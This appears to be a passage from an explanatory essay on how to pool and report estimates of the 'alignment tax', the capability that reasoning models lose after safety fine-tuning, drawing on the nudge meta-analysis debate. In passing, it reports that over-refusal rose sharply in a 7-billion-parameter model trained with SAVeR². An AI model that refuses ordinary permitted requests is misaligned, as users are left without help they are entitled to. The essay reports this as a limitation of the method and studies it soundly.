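The same authors' *Meaningless Means #1* (2022) looks at the largest and smallest effects on food choices in the nudge meta-analysis. In one study, cafeteria customers ate much more pasta when the portions were 50% bigger, an effect of 3.08 standard deviations. In the other, a menu with a separate section for vegetarian dishes had an effect of −0.24. The average of the two is 1.42, which would not help a restaurant planning either change. The researcher behind the pasta study told the authors that it did not involve nudging.

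*Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025) describes a meta-analysis of attempts to correct scientific misinformation. Its average effect was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero, and the paper concluded that the attempts had failed on average. But that average combined two outcomes. People partly corrected their beliefs (an effect of 0.48), and the part of the false belief that remained counted as a negative effect (−0.39). Simmons compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five pounds not lost would suggest that the diet did nothing.

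Mixing baselines would cause the same problem with the alignment tax. After training on SafeChain, s1.1-32B scored 7.1 points lower on average than the reasoning model it came from and 15.6 points higher than the original instruct model. Averaging the two results gives a gain of about 4 points, which is wrong for both comparisons.

### The reply

Maximilian Maier and colleagues had reanalysed the nudge data and found no evidence of an average effect after adjusting for publication bias. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, they concede that good practice would not pool such different nudges, and say they did so only because the original meta-analysis had. But they defend pooling for three purposes:

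- **Correcting extreme results.** In a study of 46 adolescents, reminders to go to bed had no overall effect on sleep. But Simonsohn and colleagues found that the nudge meta-analysis had included only the result for the 20 non-Hispanic white participants, an effect of 1.18 standard deviations. Combining that result with the average and spread for similar nudges reduces the estimate to 0.07.
- **Predicting a typical effect.** The average is the expected effect of a nudge chosen at random, which could help a policymaker who is deciding whether to use more nudges in, say, healthcare.
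- **Measuring the spread.** After the adjustment, they estimate that only 21.5% of nudge effects exceed 0.3 standard deviations.

Simonsohn and colleagues answer that this confuses a meaningless average with an average of things that vary. A family's average height in inches is meaningful even if the heights differ greatly. But if one building is two storeys high and another is two metres high, averaging the numbers gives a meaningless "2", with a standard deviation of zero.

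A small τ does not show that results on the alignment tax should be pooled. A pool of accuracy losses, refusal rates and win rates could have a small τ by coincidence, so analysts have to decide whether results measure the same thing before they calculate anything.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, and mostly about how similar studies have to be before they are averaged. Simonsohn and colleagues accept that an average can be informative when the studies have identical manipulations and measures, and Maier and colleagues would like to see more meta-analyses of specific kinds of nudge.

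The defence also depends on what "a nudge chosen at random" means. Higgins and colleagues point out that the population in a random-effects model is imaginary. Researchers design each study in response to earlier ones, rather than picking it at random from a list of possible studies. The average therefore predicts the effect of a random nudge only if the nudges people will use resemble those researchers have studied.

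### How the average depends on the mix

The six GPQA results meet most of the critics' conditions. They share a test, a unit, a number of training examples and a number of passes through the data. What varies, apart from the model, is the safety dataset and how much safer it made the model. The average tax was 17.7 points with DirectRefusal and 5.4 with SafeChain, so for any mix of the two,

average tax = share of DirectRefusal × 17.7 + share of SafeChain × 5.4

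The next table applies this formula to five mixes. The last column gives the standard deviation of the true tax, assuming the tax does not vary between models trained on the same dataset. The meta-regression's best estimate was that there is no such variation, but that estimate is very uncertain.

| Share of settings with DirectRefusal | Average tax | Standard deviation of the true tax |
|---|---|---|
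| None | 5.4 | 0 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 11.6 | 6.2 |
| 90% | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| All | 17.7 | 0 |

If half the settings use SafeChain and half use DirectRefusal, the average tax is about 11.6 points. If nine in ten use SafeChain, it is about 6.6, although neither dataset has changed. The spread, τ, also depends on the mix, so reporting it alongside the average does not solve the problem.

The critics are therefore right that 11.6 points is not a property of safety training in general. It reflects Huang and colleagues' choice to train each model once on each dataset. The mix of datasets in the published literature also depends on researchers' choices. Several teams have used DirectRefusal since, sometimes mainly as a comparison for their own remedy. If few developers would train a product on a thousand copies of the same sentence of reasoning, an average over published results will overstate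 how much capability developers usually lose.

But defenders of the pooled average are right that it has a clear meaning once the analyst states the mix of datasets. If the analyst also publishes the average for each dataset, readers can recalculate the figure for a mix that suits them. A developer who has already chosen a dataset needs only the average for that dataset.

The objection about invalid studies also holds up. Jiang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model gained 24.4 points on HumanEval after training on SafeChain, probably because its starting score was far too low. Pooling this gain with the six GPQA taxes would lower the simple average tax from 11.5 points to 6.4. Collecting more studies would not necessarily correct the error, because a starting score that is too low always makes the tax look smaller.

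### The share of settings beyond a threshold

An analyst can also report how many settings are likely to have a tax above some threshold. Mathur and VanderWeele (2018), in *New metrics for meta-analyses of heterogeneous effects*, proposed reporting the share of true effects that are large enough to matter and the share that are similarly large in the opposite direction. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, adapted the idea to match the usual prediction interval.

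One of their examples shows why this is useful. Across 16 studies, women who had the same midwife or small team throughout pregnancy were on average 9% less likely to have a caesarean section, and the confidence interval excluded zero. But only 9.4% of comparable studies would be expected to show a reduction of at least 20%, if that is the smallest reduction that counts as important. A pooled average can therefore be clearly different from zero even when the effect is rarely large enough to matter.

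The simplest calculation assumes that the true taxes follow a normal distribution. With an average of 11.6 points and a τ of 6.0, a tax of 5 points is 1.1 standard deviations below the average, and a tax of zero is 1.9 below. About 86% of comparable settings would lose more than 5 points, and about 3% would gain. These percentages are easier for a developer to use than τ, but they leave out several things.

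These shares are calculated as if six results had established the average and τ exactly. The method of Siemens and colleagues allows for uncertainty in the average and replaces the normal distribution with a wider one, which changes the shares to 81% and 7.5%. It still relies on a single estimate of τ, although the six results are compatible with values from zero to about 18 points. If τ were zero, every setting would lose 11.6 points. If it were 18, then under the normal distribution only 64% of settings would lose more than 5 points, and 26% would gain.

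Siemens and colleagues made a similar check on 22 trials of exercise programmes for people with heart failure. They estimated that the programme would do meaningful harm in 0.1% to 9.1% of comparable trials, depending on τ. They think five studies may be enough for a narrow question if the studies are fairly large and use similar methods, but prefer at least ten if the question is broader or the studies are smaller or more varied.

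A pooled figure also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution of true effects. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) examines two reanalyses that put the average effect of nudging near zero, although 91% of the published effects were positive. Both assumed that true effects follow a normal distribution, which is symmetrical. The positive results looked like the right half of a distribution centred near zero, and this implied that researchers had left a matching set of negative results unpublished. But the published results would look much the same if most nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones, so the data cannot show which explanation is correct.

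In the GPQA example, the true taxes may well form two clusters, one for each dataset. If every DirectRefusal setting lost 17.7 points and every SafeChain setting lost 5.4, all of them would lose more than 5 points but only half would lose more than 6. Under the normal distribution, raising the threshold from 5 to 6 points reduces the share of settings that exceed it only from 86% to 82%. The choice of threshold could therefore matter much more than it does under the normal distribution. Siemens and colleagues advise choosing it before the analysis, based on what matters to the people affected, whereas the 5 points used here is just a round number.

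### Four common claims

Many statements about the alignment tax are stronger than their evidence supports. For four of them, the table gives the strongest version that the main evidence supports.

| Common claim | What the evidence allows |
|---|---|
| "Large models pay no tax." | After RLHF, Anthropic's 13- and 52-billion-parameter models from 2022 scored about the same as their pretrained versions or better, averaged over seven tests. Its models below about 10 billion parameters scored worse. |
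| "The trade-off is unavoidable." | When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three reasoning models on each of two sets of refusals, GPQA scores fell all six times, by 1 to 23 points. |
| "This method removes the tax." | SAVeR² made DeepSeek-R1-Distill models of three sizes much safer, and their average capability scores changed by between a gain of 1.5 points and a loss of 0.7. |
| "Safety training costs X points on average." | In the Safety Tax experiment, safety training lowered GPQA scores by about 12 points on average, with equal weight for DirectRefusal and SafeChain. |

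The claim about large models has to specify the company and the training, because OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model scored much lower on several tests after ordinary RLHF. Anthropic's comparison also can't show that harmlessness training alone had no tax. A narrower claim about size has some support, since the tax was lower in Qwen3 models at 8 billion parameters than at 0.6 billion with all six methods Lee and colleagues tried.

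An average cannot establish that the trade-off is unavoidable, because that is a claim about every possible method. Huang and colleagues wrote only that it "seems" unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, a sequence they describe as a simplified version of how companies build reasoning models. DeepSeek, whose report they quote, wrote that its final stage aims to make the model more helpful and harmless "while simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities".

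Even within that sequence, the evidence does not fully establish that a loss occurs every time, because the confidence intervals for all three SafeChain results on GPQA include zero. Higgins and colleagues note that testing whether all effects have the same sign is different from testing whether their average is zero, and that the available tests often miss real differences in sign. The SAVeR² results are also evidence that a large loss can be avoided in some settings.

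A method can seem to remove the tax on one capability test but not on another. When Xie and colleagues had s1.1-7B restate the DirectRefusal data before training on it, the model's GPQA score fell from 39.9% to 37.9%. The standard error of that difference is about 5 points, so a team that ran only GPQA might have reported that the tax was gone. But the model's MATH500 score fell from 81.4% to 65.6%. Xie and colleagues claim only that the method mitigates the tax, which is fair.

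Sun, Liu and colleagues go further and say that SAVeR² effectively eliminates the tax. To support that, they would need an equivalence test and a comparison with a model trained on the same reasoning problems but no safety data. They should also limit the claim to the abilities they tested, since over-refusal rose sharply in their 7-billion-parameter model.

The claim that safety training lowers capability by a certain number of points on average needs the most qualification. Nobody appears to have pooled the wider literature, so there is no general figure to cite. The figure of about 12 points is an average over six settings, and a reader would need much more information to interpret it.

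### What a pooled claim must state

Any pooled figure for the alignment tax should come with at least seven pieces of information. The table gives them for the six GPQA results.

| Information | In the GPQA example |
|---|---|
| Population | 32-billion-parameter reasoning models built from Qwen-32B-instruct, with all weights fine-tuned on 1,000 refusals; half the settings use DirectRefusal and half use SafeChain |
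| Baseline | The reasoning model before safety training |
| Outcome | Percentage points lost on the 198 questions of GPQA |
| Safety gain | The harmful score fell by 28 points on average, with results from a rise of 1 to a fall of 60 |
| Independent comparisons | Three baselines, all from one original model and one laboratory |
| τ | 6.0 points, with a 95% interval from 0 to about 18 |
| Prediction interval | A bonus of 7 points to a loss of 30 |

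Leaving out the baseline could reverse the conclusion. The same six safety-trained models that show a pooled tax of 11.6 points scored 2.6 points higher on GPQA, on average, than the instruct model. Leaving out the safety gain would hide that one of the six became no safer.

The number of independent comparisons behind an average is easy to overlook. Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?*, found that 57% of the meta-analyses included more than one estimate from the same study, and that many did not account for the resulting dependence. A reader told only that an average combines six estimates of the tax may assume that they came from six separate experiments.

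If an analyst can't supply this information, it is better to plot each result with its confidence interval and leave out the average. Simonsohn and colleagues favour such plots because seeing the separate effects can suggest testable explanations for why they differ.
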